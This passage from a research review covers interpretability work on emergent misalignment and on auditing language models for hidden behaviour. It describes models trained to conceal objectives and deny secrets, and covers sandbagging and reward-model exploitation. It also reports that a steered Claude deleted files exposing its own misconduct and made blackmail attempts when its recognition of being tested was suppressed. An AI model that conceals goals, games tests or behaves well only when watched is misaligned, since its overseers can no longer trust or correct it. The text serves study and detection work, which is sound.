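| Risky financial advice | 50.7% | 12.5% | 55.3% |
| Dangerous sports advice | 41.7% | 11.1% | 42.6% |

The comparison with random heads is good evidence that the chosen heads matter, although the test used only nine prompts. The chosen heads still leave much of the behaviour unexplained, especially in the medical model.

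All three datasets consist of people asking for advice and getting bad answers. In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) tested whether the direction is still shared when the datasets differ more. In an Olmo model, the directions from medical and financial advice had an average similarity of 0.77. The directions from medical advice and insecure code were essentially unrelated, with a similarity of −0.04.

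The Olmo model trained on medical advice gave misaligned answers 4.48% of the time. Ablating the direction found in that model lowered this to 1.30%, but ablating the direction from the insecure-code model raised it to 15.28%. Removing the shared direction therefore does not reduce misalignment in every model.

When Li and colleagues rewrote advice as code, or code as advice, while keeping the content, misalignment fell by an average of 52.5%. Since format matters this much, the shared direction may be specific to models trained on advice rather than common to emergent misalignment in general. But a direction computed as a difference of averages can also reflect style, and if the code model's misaligned answers look more like code, its direction will partly represent that. OpenAI's toxic persona feature became more active after both kinds of training, although the code-trained model had the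 most unusual pattern across the ten features. The two kinds of training may therefore share some of the mechanism even where their overall directions differ.

### Early warning, screening and repair

The best evidence that examining the model's internals revealed something before behavioural tests did comes from an experiment by Wang and colleagues, who fine-tuned GPT-4o on datasets with different shares of bad examples. When 5% of the examples were bad, the toxic persona feature was already substantially more active, but the misalignment score was still zero. Misaligned answers appeared only when the share reached 25% for health advice and 75% for code.

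It is less clear what the feature's activity indicated. The models with 5% bad data might never have misbehaved, in which case the feature responded to bad data but not to a bad model. Or they might have misbehaved too rarely for 44 prompts to reveal it. A model that the team trained to cheat on programming tasks is a more convincing example. It also scored zero on the standard test while the feature was more active, but other behavioural tests showed that it had become more deceptive and more likely to sabotage oversight.

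The researchers knew which feature to watch only because earlier tests had shown them the misbehaviour. They therefore repeated the first step without the test prompts, comparing activations on the fine-tuning data alone. The toxic persona feature and three sarcasm features were among the 100 features whose activation had risen most. An analyst reading those 100 could plausibly have become suspicious, but would still have needed some idea of the misbehaviour to test which features caused it. The team acknowledges this was a relatively easy case, with a known and obvious behaviour and only a short period of training.

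A more ambitious use is to predict whether training on a dataset will cause misalignment. Runjin Chen and colleagues proposed persona vectors for this in 2025. A persona vector is a model's average activations when prompted to show a trait, such as evil, minus its average activations when prompted to show the opposite. To screen a dataset, researchers run it through the model before fine-tuning and measure how far the activations extend along each vector.

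Villegas-Suarez, Freire and colleagues (2026), in *Knowingly Wrong*, tested this method on a hard case. They fine-tuned a Qwen model on false statements about recent events, with no harmful content. For each of 12 events, they made one dataset with answers from a model told to assert the false outcome and never admit that it was false, and another with answers from a model given a coherent story in which the outcome was true. The coherent-story dataset caused less misalignment for 11 of the 12 events.

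Filters that look for harmful text flagged at most 2.2% of either kind of dataset. Persona vectors did better, since both kinds scored higher than true statements on hallucination, dishonesty and manipulativeness. But the two kinds scored about the same, so the vectors detected falsehood without showing which would do more damage.

In another experiment, the team made training answers in mathematics, trivia, cooking and sports increasingly wrong. In mathematics, the rate of misaligned answers rose from 4% to over 60%. A black-box measure, the probability the original model gave to such wrong answers in multiple-choice questions, was a good predictor of later misalignment. Lower probability went with more misalignment, with a correlation stronger than 0.8 in every subject, though each subject had only five levels of wrongness. Persona-vector scores also rose with wrongness, so in this experiment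 they had no obvious advantage over the black-box measure.

Looking inside the models suggested a cause that the text of the training data would not reveal. After fine-tuning, every model asserted its false fact, but a probe for truth showed that some still represented the original fact as true. These models were the most misaligned. Villegas-Suarez and colleagues suggest that the conflict between what a model states and what it represents as true produces the misalignment. But the probe measures this after training, so it cannot screen data in advance.

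The most practical repair was further fine-tuning on good examples, which did not depend on the internal account and might have been tried by anyone who knew only the behaviour. Wang and colleagues fine-tuned the insecure-code model on about 120 examples of secure code, which reduced its misalignment score to 0.1%. A similar amount of correct health advice reduced it to 0.5%.

Later work raises doubts about how general such quick repairs are. Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, first found that about 40 examples of good financial advice realigned a Qwen model. But the good answers were much longer than the bad ones, and once the team matched their lengths, the rapid recovery largely disappeared. Earlier work had also linked the onset of misalignment to a sudden turn in the direction of the weight changes, but the team found that this turn did not consistently coincide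 with changes in behaviour.

Intervening on a model's activations can prevent emergent misalignment. Before any fine-tuning, Nadaf had a model read the same answers after descriptions of the speaker as either reckless or careful. He used the differences in its activations to find a small set of "persona" directions, then removed them throughout fine-tuning on bad advice. Misaligned answers fell from 27.7% to zero, while removing random directions left the rate at 27.5%. But the model also stopped giving the bad advice it was being trained to give, so the experiment can't show whether Nadaf had removed a mechanism for misalignment or the model's whole ability to represent a bad character.

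The details of such a repair matter. Nadaf cites a 2026 experiment by Drake and Eberstadt in which steering a model away from a persona direction during training, instead of removing the direction, raised misalignment from 24% to 51%. The model seems to have learned to compensate for the steering, though the experiment used only one training run for each condition.

### Why a narrow lesson generalises

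A direction can control misalignment without explaining how training on insecure code produces it. Soligo and colleagues built their direction from the difference between misaligned and aligned answers, so it is not very surprising that adding or removing it changes how misaligned the answers are. The direction may only describe the behaviour in terms of the model's activations. To explain the generalisation, researchers also have to show why the training data moved the model along that direction when a smaller change confined to code would have fitted the same data.

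Li and colleagues make this criticism and propose instead that emergent misalignment is ordinary generalisation from the training examples. They used the original model's activations to measure how close each test prompt was to the training data. The closer a prompt was, the more harmful the fine-tuned model's answers tended to be, with an average correlation of −0.73 between distance and harmfulness. These distances can therefore be used to predict, before any fine-tuning, which prompts will bring out the problem. The correlation comes from averages over groups of up to 20 prompts, at the layer where it was strongest, so predictions for single prompts would be less accurate. It also doesn't explain why a prompt close to the training data should get a malicious answer rather than just an incompetent one.

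They argue that the model has not simply taken on an evil persona, because models that are told to be evil show no such pattern. The average correlation for those models was close to zero (−0.08), but individual models ranged from −0.66 to +0.69, so some had strong patterns in opposite directions. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) raises another possibility, that fine-tuning damages the model's ability to keep different characters apart. To test this, it proposes fine-tuning on harmful data while forcing the model to preserve that ability. If the model still became misaligned, a shift towards a bad character would be the better explanation.

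Defenders of the persona account can reply that the relevant structure exists before the model is trained on the bad data. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) found that directions taken from early in a model's original training still steered the finished model. Nadaf added his persona directions to a model that had not been trained on the bad advice, and up to 45.4% of its answers became misaligned. Yet removing the same directions from an already misaligned model eliminated only about a third of the misalignment. The directions seem to matter more for acquiring the behaviour than for producing it afterwards.

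In 2026 Soligo and colleagues asked why training finds the general solution and not the narrow one. They could train a model to give bad advice on only one topic, but they had to add a penalty for changing its answers on other topics. The general solution was more efficient, meaning that it improved the fit to the training data more for a change of the same size. It was also more stable, meaning that small disturbances worsened the fit less.

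An intuitive explanation is that giving bad advice only about medicine requires a model to change its answers and to limit that change to medical questions. If every training example is medical, training does not reward that limit. A model that already represents a reckless adviser can fit all the examples by shifting towards that character on every topic.

In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) looked for a narrower solution by varying how the learning rate changed during training. None of the schedules they tried produced a model that fitted the bad financial advice equally well and was clearly better aligned elsewhere. This supports the idea that the general solution is easier to reach, though the search covered one model and one dataset.

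The persona account explains why the lesson spreads, which goes beyond finding a control direction, but it is less useful for predicting which data will cause misalignment. Vetter and colleagues collected human-written web texts about villains and domination that strongly activated the persona features, but training on them did not reliably cause misalignment. Training on question-and-answer pairs that a language model wrote from the same material did change behaviour. Human authorship probably doesn't explain the difference, because Zhang and colleagues caused misalignment with human-written answers from a chemistry forum. Even the most upvoted answers caused it, though less than the most downvoted ones, and the persona account would have given no reason to expect this from good chemistry answers.

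## Auditing models for hidden behaviour: internal tools against black-box tools

The researchers who traced emergent misalignment knew from earlier tests which misbehaviour to look for, but an auditor examining a new model may not. To compare tools for finding unknown misbehaviour, researchers use auditing games. One group trains a model to have a hidden goal, secret or quirk, and usually to deny having it. Auditors who don't know what it is then try to find it with a fixed set of tools. The trainers know the answer, so they can count how often each tool leads auditors to it. Researchers call a model with a deliberately planted flaw a model organism, by analogy with the mice and fruit flies used in biology.

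### A hidden objective and four teams

Samuel Marks, Johannes Treutlein and colleagues at Anthropic ran the best-known auditing game in March 2025. Their model's hidden objective was to get high scores from reward models, which rate a chatbot's answers during training. They first trained it on invented documents about errors that reward models make, such as scoring recipes higher if they contain chocolate. They then trained it to exploit some of these errors and to conceal its objective. The model also exploited errors described only in the documents, so its odd behaviours had a common cause that auditors could find.

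Four teams audited the model, and three found the objective. Those three had access to the model's internals and training data, and between them they used sparse autoencoder features, behavioural attacks and searches of the data. The fourth team could only send the model prompts and did not find the objective.

The result seems to favour internal access, but the successful teams also had the training data, so the game can't show which of the two they needed. Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* points out that a small part of that data consisted of obviously suspicious documents, so some solutions amounted to "a fancy semantic search". An auditor of a real model might have no such documents to find.

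Human teams can play an auditing game only once, because afterwards they know the answer. Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, released an open copy of the model for others to audit. Most later comparisons use language models as auditors and repeat the game many times.

### Secrets that models deny knowing

Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025), in *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, trained three kinds of model to use a secret while denying it. One gives hints about a word, such as "gold", without ever writing it. Another follows instructions written in Base64, a simple encoding, but won't reveal them. The third gives advice suited to a user of one gender but denies knowing anything about the user's gender. The auditor, a smaller language model, guessed the secret from a single exchange and the output of one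 tool.

The best tools were black-box. In prefilling, the auditor writes the beginning of the model's answer, such as "My secret is:", and lets the model continue. In user persona sampling, the model writes the user's next message, and its training to keep the secret may not carry over to that role. With these tools, the auditor uncovered the encoded instruction and the user's gender more than 90% of the time. Almost no tool revealed the secret word when the auditor asked for it directly, because training had suppressed that English word. Asking for the word in another language helped.

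Internal tools also improved the auditor's guesses, but by less. These tools included sparse autoencoders and the logit lens, which converts an activation from a middle layer directly into scores for tokens. When Cywiński and colleagues applied the same tools to the original models, the auditor's guesses generally did not improve, so the tools were detecting something the extra training had added.

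The internal tools did worse on direct questions because the secret word is often missing from the model's activations. The model can refuse to reveal the word without computing it. The word is more likely to be present when the model is using it, for example to give a hint, but then the answer may also give it away.

### AuditBench

In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) compared more tools on a wider range of behaviours. They planted 14 behaviours in copies of Llama 3.3 70B, from constant flattery to a subtle preference for Russia's geopolitical interests. For each behaviour, they trained some copies on example conversations and others on documents describing it. They then trained every copy not to confess, using either a weaker or a stronger method. This produced 56 models.

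The auditor was an agent built on Claude Haiku 4.5. It could always chat with the audited model, and in most conditions it also had one extra tool. It made 16 attempts per model with each tool, and an attempt succeeded if any of its ten final guesses matched the planted behaviour. This rule is lenient because an attempt could succeed even if nine of its guesses were wrong.

| Tool added to ordinary chat | Access | Success rate |
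|---|---|---|
| None | Black-box | 35.5% |
| Text completion, with a second model writing varied prompts | Black-box | 58.0% |
| User persona sampling, with the same help | Black-box | 53.2% |
| Prefilling, with the same help | Black-box | 51.6% |
| Any of these three without the help | Black-box | 34.5–35.0% |
| Steering towards honesty | Internal | 22.3% |

Whether the internal tools helped depended on how Sheshadri and colleagues had trained the model. On document-trained models with the weaker concealment training, five internal tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. They made little difference on the matching conversation-trained models. With the stronger concealment training, they lowered the success rate by three to four percentage points on both kinds of model.

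The black-box tools' lead also came mainly from document-trained models. Text completion, which gives the model raw text to continue outside the chat format, reached 86.6% on the easier of these models. A model trained on documents about its own behaviour may produce more of them, which would not help find a behaviour that arose in another way. On the hardest models, which were trained on example conversations and given the stronger concealment training, no tool beat ordinary chat by more than 2.1 points.

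Some audits failed even though the tool had produced useful evidence. One model cheated on impossible programming problems by hard-coding the answers to the tests. A sparse autoencoder found a feature for the input and output formats of competitive programming problems, but the agent asked only general questions about puzzles and code. Steering towards honesty made models report faults they did not have, which led the agent to pursue false leads. The success rates therefore measure each tool together with this particular agent, and a more capable auditor might make better use of the same evidence.

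An internal tool can also help an auditor find a behaviour without explaining it. In one document-trained model biased against AI regulation, the agent found the bias in 1 of 16 attempts by chatting and in 8 of 16 with a sparse autoencoder. The agent identified AI policy as a possible topic from the autoencoder's features, then established the bias by asking the model about it. This did not show how the network produced the biased answers. Prefilling, with a second model's help, uncovered the bias in 15 of 16 attempts but did not explain it either.

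Black-box tools do not always outperform internal ones. The UK's AI Security Institute had one team create models that deliberately underperform on tests, a behaviour called sandbagging, and studied ten ways of detecting it. According to Sheshadri and colleagues, black-box access was not enough to identify these models. Sandbagging is hard to detect from outputs because a model that hides an ability can give the same wrong answers as one that lacks it. *How to train your model organism* (2026), which planted biases in models answering clinical questions, also found that results depended on the type of behaviour. All three internal tools helped an auditing agent find racial bias, but steering made it worse at finding age bias.

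### When the model's own explanation is false

An internal tool can look useful only because the auditor did not prompt the model well enough. In *Pando*, Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) call this the elicitation confounder and designed a benchmark to control for it. They fine-tuned 720 copies of a small Gemma model to make yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to buy a car, from ten pieces of information. Each copy followed a hidden rule that used one to four of them. Some copies also learned to explain their rule truthfully, some learned no explanation, and some learned to give a confident explanation based on the wrong information. The auditor saw ten decisions and had to predict others.

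| What the auditor had besides the ten decisions | True explanations | No explanations | False explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 73.0% | 75.0% | 75.0% |
| The model's explanation, obtained by prefilling | 81.8% | 76.4% | 73.1% |
| Relevance patching | 79.4% | 79.7% | 78.7% |
| Sparse autoencoder features | 72.0% | 74.9% | 74.9% |
| Circuit tracing | 70.7% | 73.3% | 75.5% |

Asking the model worked best when its explanations were true. When they were false or missing, the best tool was relevance patching, an internal method that uses gradients to estimate how much each piece of information contributed to the decision. Circuit tracing (the method behind attribution graphs), sparse autoencoders and the logit lens gave no reliable benefit.

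Zhong and colleagues also proved a limit on what an internal tool can add:

gain in accuracy ≤ √(I / 2)

Here I is the information, measured in nats, that the tool's output provides about a new decision beyond what the auditor can get from the observed decisions, the model's explanation and the new input. If I is 0.005, the gain is at most √0.0025, or five percentage points. If the tool adds no information, the gain is zero. This limit applies to an ideal auditor. A real auditor may overlook something in the ten decisions, and a tool can help by drawing attention to it.

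Whether a piece of information belonged to the rule explained about 56% of the variation in relevance patching's scores, but only 2% of the variation in the logit lens's scores. The logit lens's scores depended mostly on which piece of information was being scored, so, like probes, they showed what the model represented rather than what it used.

Even relevance patching beat a simple black-box program by only 0.2 points on the models with false explanations. The program, which searched for decision rules consistent with the ten examples, scored 78.5%. It had an advantage because it assumed the right kind of rule, but the auditors were also at a disadvantage because they couldn't choose which decisions to see. An auditor who could change one piece of information at a time and see whether the decision changed would learn much of what relevance patching provides, without access to the model's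 internals.

### Whether planted behaviour resembles natural behaviour

The results of these games matter for real audits only if planted behaviours are about as easy to find as natural ones. Cywiński and colleagues found that training their early word-hinting model on little besides the secret had biased its activations towards the word, which made internal tools look unrealistically effective. For the final version, they added ten times as much unrelated chat to the training data.

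In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) tested how much the method of planting a behaviour affects how easily tools find it. They gave small models one of three harmless quirks: false beliefs about baking cakes, a preference for Italian food, or a habit of mentioning submarines in military contexts. They planted each quirk in seven ways and adjusted the training so that versions with the same quirk displayed it about equally often. Internal tools found the quirk easily in some versions and hardly at all in others. The ranking of the seven methods also changed with the quirk, the tool and the original model. Adding unrelated training data had no consistent effect. In eight comparisons using a tool that describes activations in words, it made the quirk harder to find in two, easier in two, and made little difference in four.

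The most realistic method of training in quirks changed the data in one of the model's original training stages instead of adding a stage at the end. It often produced the quirks that were hardest to find. Quirks were also harder to find when the team trained a different model on the outputs of one that already had the quirk. The tool that describes activations identified the quirk 16.3% of the time in these models, compared with 41.1% in directly trained ones.

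The best results generally came from comparing a model with a version that lacked the quirk. A company can do this with its own earlier versions, but an outside auditor may not have access to them. The experiment used models of about a billion parameters, so larger models could behave differently.

These results suggest that games with planted behaviours make internal tools look more effective than they are. But there are also reasons to think natural behaviours could be easier to find. For example, the models in AuditBench were trained to resist confessing, whereas a model with an accidental flaw would not have been. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) treats it as an open question whether a tool that helps with planted behaviours will help with natural ones.

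### Claude Sonnet 4.5's awareness of being tested

Before releasing Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September 2025, Anthropic had to interpret a behaviour that nobody had planted. The model never misbehaved in 100 invented scenarios that gave it the opportunity, but in over 80% of its answers it wrote that the situation looked like a test. It might have been well behaved in general, or only when it recognised a test. Fortune (2025) reported that Apollo Research, which tested the model independently, also could not rule out that awareness of being tested was partly responsible for its low rates of deception.

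Behavioural testers could discard every answer that mentions a test, but they would miss cases where the model recognises a test without mentioning it. Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* describes a search for this unspoken recognition, in which researchers used a sparse autoencoder to compare the model with a version from earlier in training. Features for fake, suspicious or fictional content had become more active on the test scenarios, even before the model wrote anything.

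The researchers then tried to suppress this recognition with 14 vectors. Ten were sparse autoencoder features. The other four were differences in activations between paired short prompts, such as one describing the assistant as being tested and one describing it as talking with a user. They steered the model away from each vector at every token while it worked through the scenarios.

Every vector made the model mention tests less often. Some also raised the rate of misaligned actions from zero to at most 8–9%, though most kept it at 5% or below. In one scenario, the model normally refused to delete files that would expose its own misconduct. When the pair about testing and talking to a user was suppressed, it did its routine work and then deleted the files. Its normal answer had not mentioned a test, which suggests that it had recognised the test without saying so and that this had affected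 its behaviour.

Steering can also change behaviour by damaging the model. To check, the researchers steered with ten random features at the same strength as the chosen ones, and this caused no misaligned actions. The vectors may also have contained something about ethics as well as tests. This seems less likely because the paired prompts do not refer to good or bad conduct, but Anthropic could not rule it out. An earlier version of the model provided some evidence without steering. Among its answers that did not mention a test, the features' activity weakly predicted which were misaligned.

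Steering raised misaligned actions from zero to a few per cent in scenarios about sabotaging research, but the rate stayed at zero in scenarios about financial crime. The steered model still did no worse than its predecessor, Claude Sonnet 4, which misbehaved in about 11% of the invented scenarios and over 40% of the research ones. Recognising tests therefore seems to explain some of Sonnet 4.5's good behaviour but not all of its improvement.

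Anthropic found no sign that the model was trying to fool its evaluators. It suggested that recognising a test might simply make ethical principles more prominent, but its researchers did not know the mechanism. Google DeepMind's team goes further than this evidence when it describes the model as "deliberately choosing the most ethical action to pass".

The researchers wanted to change one condition of the test and see whether the behaviour changed. They already knew which concept they wanted to suppress, and two contrasting prompts were enough to find a direction for it. Google DeepMind reports that the best vector came from a single pair of prompts and that sparse autoencoder features did not beat it, and treats the case as an argument for simple methods. Like Peng and colleagues, Nanda (2025), in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, favours sparse autoencoders for discovering unexpected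 concepts, not for detecting or controlling known ones. In this case, the autoencoder showed that features for fake content had grown stronger, and the paired prompts gave an effective way to suppress them.

A black-box method might have done the same job. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) studied a model trained to put a marker in its output when it recognised a test without saying so. The marker almost disappeared when the model was told in its instructions that it was not being evaluated, which worked better than steering with vectors. But this might not work on a model that has learned to recognise tests from realistic clues, particularly if testers often include such a statement.

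Attempts to suppress test awareness in other models have had mixed results. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) found that probes could distinguish tests from ordinary use in all six open models it examined. But in three models studied in *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026), steering along a direction that represents this distinction barely changed behaviour when done at a single layer, and intervention at several layers was needed. *Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) found that suppressing test awareness in a 49-billion-parameter model based on Llama hardly changed its measured self-preservation bias.

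In June 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 5 mentioned being tested significantly more often than earlier models, and that its internal representations could largely distinguish tests from real use. Anthropic described the effects on the model's behaviour so far as modest.

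## Translating activations into text

Most of the internal tools in these auditing games gave the auditor output that still needed interpreting, such as a list of features. Other tools describe activations in words. By 2024, researchers had trained language models to do this for narrow tasks, and since late 2025 they have built more general tools. Unlike a circuit or an attribution graph, these descriptions are not meant to reconstruct the model's computation.

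### Activation oracles

An activation oracle is a language model trained to answer questions about a model's activations. In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) made each oracle from a copy of the model they wanted to study.

They first run the studied model on a prompt and save activations from a middle layer. They then write a prompt for the oracle that contains a question and one placeholder token for each saved activation. After the oracle's second layer, they add each saved activation v to the oracle's own activation h at the matching placeholder:

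h′ = h + ‖h‖ × v / ‖v‖

This rescales v to the length of h, so activations from different layers have a suitable size. The oracle then generates its answer as usual.

The oracle is trained to match known answers on about a million examples. Some examples ask about the hidden instructions behind a conversation, such as the tone the assistant had to adopt. Others ask yes-or-no questions, such as whether a film review is positive, and the rest ask for up to 20 tokens that came just before or after the activations. The oracle succeeds if it answers correctly on tasks unlike the ones it was trained on.

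Karvonen and colleagues tested the oracles on the secret-keeping models from Cywiński and colleagues' study. With a single question, an oracle named the hidden word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier tool that used the model's internals. The oracles matched or beat the best black-box tool on two of the three kinds of secret. They were also given the difference between a model's activations before and after fine-tuning on bad advice. They could identify the topic of the advice, such as risky investments, but could not tell that anything was wrong with the model. Most of these models behaved well outside that topic, so there may have been little other bad behaviour to detect.

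An oracle might answer correctly just by text inversion, which means reconstructing the original text from the activations and reading the answer off it. An auditor, who already has the text, would learn nothing new from this. To test for it, Karvonen and colleagues taught models facts about 100 invented people, then gave each model a prompt containing only a person's name. The oracle had to name, say, the person's favourite food, which appeared in neither the prompt nor the oracle's training. Oracles for the open models were right about 14% of the time, compared with 5% without oracle training, so they were using information beyond the text. But the models gave the right answer more than 80% of the time when asked directly.

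*Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) still counts text inversion as an obstacle to evaluating oracles. It proposes training on better conversations, using activations from several layers at once and injecting them more strongly. The choice of training activations may matter too. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026), which trained some oracles on activations from models that hide a word, describes blind spots for particular concepts.

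### Natural language autoencoders

An oracle needs a question, so the auditor must already suspect something. A natural language autoencoder describes an activation without being asked anything specific. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, developed the method at Anthropic. Like a sparse autoencoder, it converts an activation into a code and rebuilds the activation from that code, but the code is English text. It has two parts, both made from copies of the studied model, and training works as follows:

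1. The verbaliser receives an activation h in place of a token's usual vector and writes a description of four or five short passages.
2. The reconstructor reads only the description and produces a vector ĥ.
3. The training procedure adjusts both parts to reduce the squared distance ‖h − ĥ‖². The reconstructor learns to predict h from the text, and reinforcement learning makes the verbaliser more likely to write descriptions that lead to small errors.

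The measure of success is the fraction of variance explained:

FVE = 1 − (average squared error) / (average squared distance from the mean activation)

Always guessing the mean activation would score 0, and perfect reconstruction would score 1. The autoencoders for three Claude models reached 0.6–0.8.

This objective does not require the text to be true or even readable. In some early runs, the descriptions became garbled while the score rose. To prevent this, the team first trained both parts on summaries containing Claude Opus 4.5's guesses about what a language model would be "thinking about" at the end of a passage, then penalised the verbaliser for moving too far from that style. This training keeps the descriptions fluent, but it also means that some of their vocabulary comes from another model's guesses.

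The descriptions have nevertheless led to discoveries. Early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian, Arabic or another language. The descriptions mentioned the language long before the model wrote in it, sometimes before the prompt gave any plausible clue. This made the team suspect that some training examples paired a translated prompt with an untranslated answer, and they found such examples.

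The team also used the method to look for unspoken awareness of being tested. They sampled 50 tokens from each answer and flagged the answer if any of the 50 descriptions mentioned a test. They flagged more than 5% of answers on 10 of 16 evaluations, including seven on which the model never mentioned a test in its output. In ordinary coding sessions the rate was 4%, and both flagged sessions were about designing evaluations. These rates are only useful for comparisons because the method can miss cases. On a blackmail scenario, it flagged fewer answers than the number in which the model openly mentioned a test.

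In the auditing game with the hidden objective, agents given a natural language autoencoder could find the objective without the training data, while sparse autoencoders did not help. The natural language autoencoder's training text contained none of the documents about reward models, but both of its parts began as copies of the audited model, which had learned from those documents. The verbaliser's output may therefore have reflected knowledge in its own weights as well as the activation. Output based on that knowledge would still help an auditor, but it would not be evidence about the activation.

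### The Jacobian lens

The Jacobian lens calculates a ranked list of single tokens instead of using a language model to write descriptions. Anthropic introduced it in July 2026 in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. The title refers to a theory that the brain makes information available for speech and reasoning by placing it in a shared workspace.

The calculation finds which tokens the model would become more likely to write, now or later, if an activation changed slightly. For one prompt, the effect on the final layer is a matrix of derivatives called a Jacobian. The researchers average it over token positions and a thousand prompts:

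J_ℓ = average of ∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t, for t′ ≥ t

Here h_ℓ,t is the residual stream at layer ℓ and position t, and h_final,t′ is the final stream at that position or a later one. To read an activation, the Jacobian lens multiplies it by J_ℓ and converts the result into token scores as the model does at its last layer. The logit lens omits J_ℓ, so it works poorly in earlier layers, where the model represents things differently than in the last layer. The Jacobian lens has no training objective. It succeeds if the highest-scoring tokens name concepts the model is using, which researchers have to test separately.

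In one test, the prompt was "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". The lens showed "spider" in the middle layers, although the word appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. The researchers measured how far the activations extended along the directions for "spider" and "ant", swapped the two amounts, and left everything else unchanged. The answer changed from 8 to 6. On 50 prompts of this kind, swaps produced the predicted answer 54% of the time in Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70% in Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

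Another experiment showed that a concept can appear in the lens without affecting the task. The researchers gave the model a Spanish passage and swapped "Spanish" for "French" while the model processed the question.

| Task | Normal answer | Answer after the swap |
|---|---|---|
| Name the passage's language | Spanish | French |
| Name a famous author in that language | Gabriel García Márquez | Victor Hugo |
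| Continue the passage | Fluent Spanish | Fluent Spanish |
| Say whether the passage changes language (it contained a French sentence) | Yes | Yes |

"Spanish" was among the top tokens in all these tasks, but only the first two answers depended on it. The lens can also miss information that the model uses. When the model broke lines of text at a consistent width, the lens showed no line lengths until a question required them.

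Anthropic's researchers also applied the lens to safety tests. In the blackmail scenario, Sonnet 4.5's activations gave tokens such as "leverage", but also "fake" and "fictional". When the researchers removed the directions for words about tests, the share of answers that mentioned a test fell from 71% to 3%, and blackmail attempts rose from 0 to 13 in 180. In a model trained to cheat on programming tasks, words such as "secretly" and "fraud" appeared at the start of answers to ordinary coding requests, but almost never did in a comparison model. However, the words already appeared after the model had trained on documents about cheating, before reinforcement learning taught it to cheat, so they could reflect familiarity with the subject as much as an intention to cheat.

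Attempts to replicate the work have had mixed results. *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper*, which Anthropic invited, confirms the core claims on Qwen 3.6 27B, though its author expects many false positives in practice. In *J Lens a failed replication on GPT 2*, the lens did worse than the logit lens at all 11 layers. The small sample of at most 150 text sequences probably doesn't fully explain this, because the review found that ten short prompts seem to be enough. GPT-2 is also far smaller than the other models and may not store intermediate results in the same way.

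Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, describe an improved version, the J++ lens. Because some positions contribute very noisy derivatives to the average, the J++ lens groups each layer's activations into clusters, calculates a Jacobian for each cluster, and combines the Jacobians using learned weights. These weights mostly discard the clusters that give poor readings. The J++ lens also changes how the derivatives are calculated and filters out spurious tokens. In the team's preliminary tests, it found the intermediate steps of a model's reasoning more reliably than the original lens.

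### Identifying an activation without explaining it

In *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, Šekrst and Geld (2026) object that a good reconstruction shows that a description contains enough information to identify the activation, but not that it correctly describes what the activation does.

Suppose a description has two parts: the activation occurs on words like "sorry" and "unfortunately", and the model is deciding to soften bad news. The reconstructor may be able to rebuild the activation from the first part alone. If someone replaced the second part with a false claim, such as that the model is estimating the reader's social class, the score would change only as far as the new wording moved the reconstructed vector. The false description might therefore score as well as the true one.

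The objection is right about the score, and part of it also applies to activation oracles. Their training rewards true answers, but only about the text and the instructions behind it, not about what an activation does. The objection applies less to the Jacobian lens because it is calculated from effects on the output. But the lens averages those effects over many prompts, and the Spanish passage shows that the average may not hold for the task being studied.

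Šekrst and Geld also criticise how the method was publicised. Anthropic's public announcement, *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), described it as turning "Claude's thoughts into text". A regulator who took this literally might treat a description as testimony, or treat the absence of a worrying description as proof that nothing was wrong. The research paper makes more careful claims and supports its case studies with other methods.

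### Invented content and hidden codes

The verbaliser can also produce false claims. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues measured this by having Claude Haiku 4.5 extract the descriptions' claims about the input text and check them. A substantial share were false, and further training did not reduce that share. Most errors were at least related to the text's subject. For a text about Korean historical records, for instance, one description included a chronicle that the text did not mention. Claims about general themes were more accurate than names or quotations, and claims that recurred at several token positions were more likely to be true. The team therefore looks for repeated themes in the descriptions.

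The two parts might also have developed a private code, in which the wording carries information that a human reader can't see. To check, the team paraphrased the descriptions, shuffled their points and translated them into French. Reconstruction became only slightly worse, so there was little sign of a code.

In another test, the researchers deleted one claim at a time. Deleting true claims hurt reconstruction more than deleting false ones, which suggests that the score favours true claims a little. But deleting a false claim related to the text also hurt more than deleting an unrelated one. Šekrst and Geld argue that one would expect these results if the score depends on closeness to the right region of activation space and true claims are usually the closest. All the deleted claims were about the input text, so the test could not show whether claims about the model's reasoning are accurate.

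Activation oracles also produce made-up content, which can draw on the question they are given. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained their own oracles and found that simple rewording could shift scores by ten percentage points. In one case, an oracle was asked about a request about bypassing electronic locks and explained the model's answer with an unrelated story about memorable brand names.

Claims about the model's beliefs are harder to check because there is no text to compare them with. For awareness of being tested, the team checked whether the measured rate of awareness changed as expected. The rate was higher on tests than in ordinary use, rose and fell when they steered the model towards or away from the idea of a test, and generally fell when they made the prompts more realistic. Šekrst and Geld reply that an activation representing artificial wording or benchmark formatting could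 change in the same way. The results show that the descriptions track something that differs between tests and real use, but not that it is a belief about being tested.

### A test by intervention

Natural language autoencoders make it easy to test a claim about what an activation does, because a researcher can edit the description and use the reconstructor to turn the edit into a steering vector. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues did this with a prompt that asked Opus 4.6 for a random odd number, while its system instructions contained a formula rewarding even ones. The model almost always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward. The test went as follows:

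1. Take the activation h at the end of the reward formula. Its description includes the claim that even numbers are rewarded.
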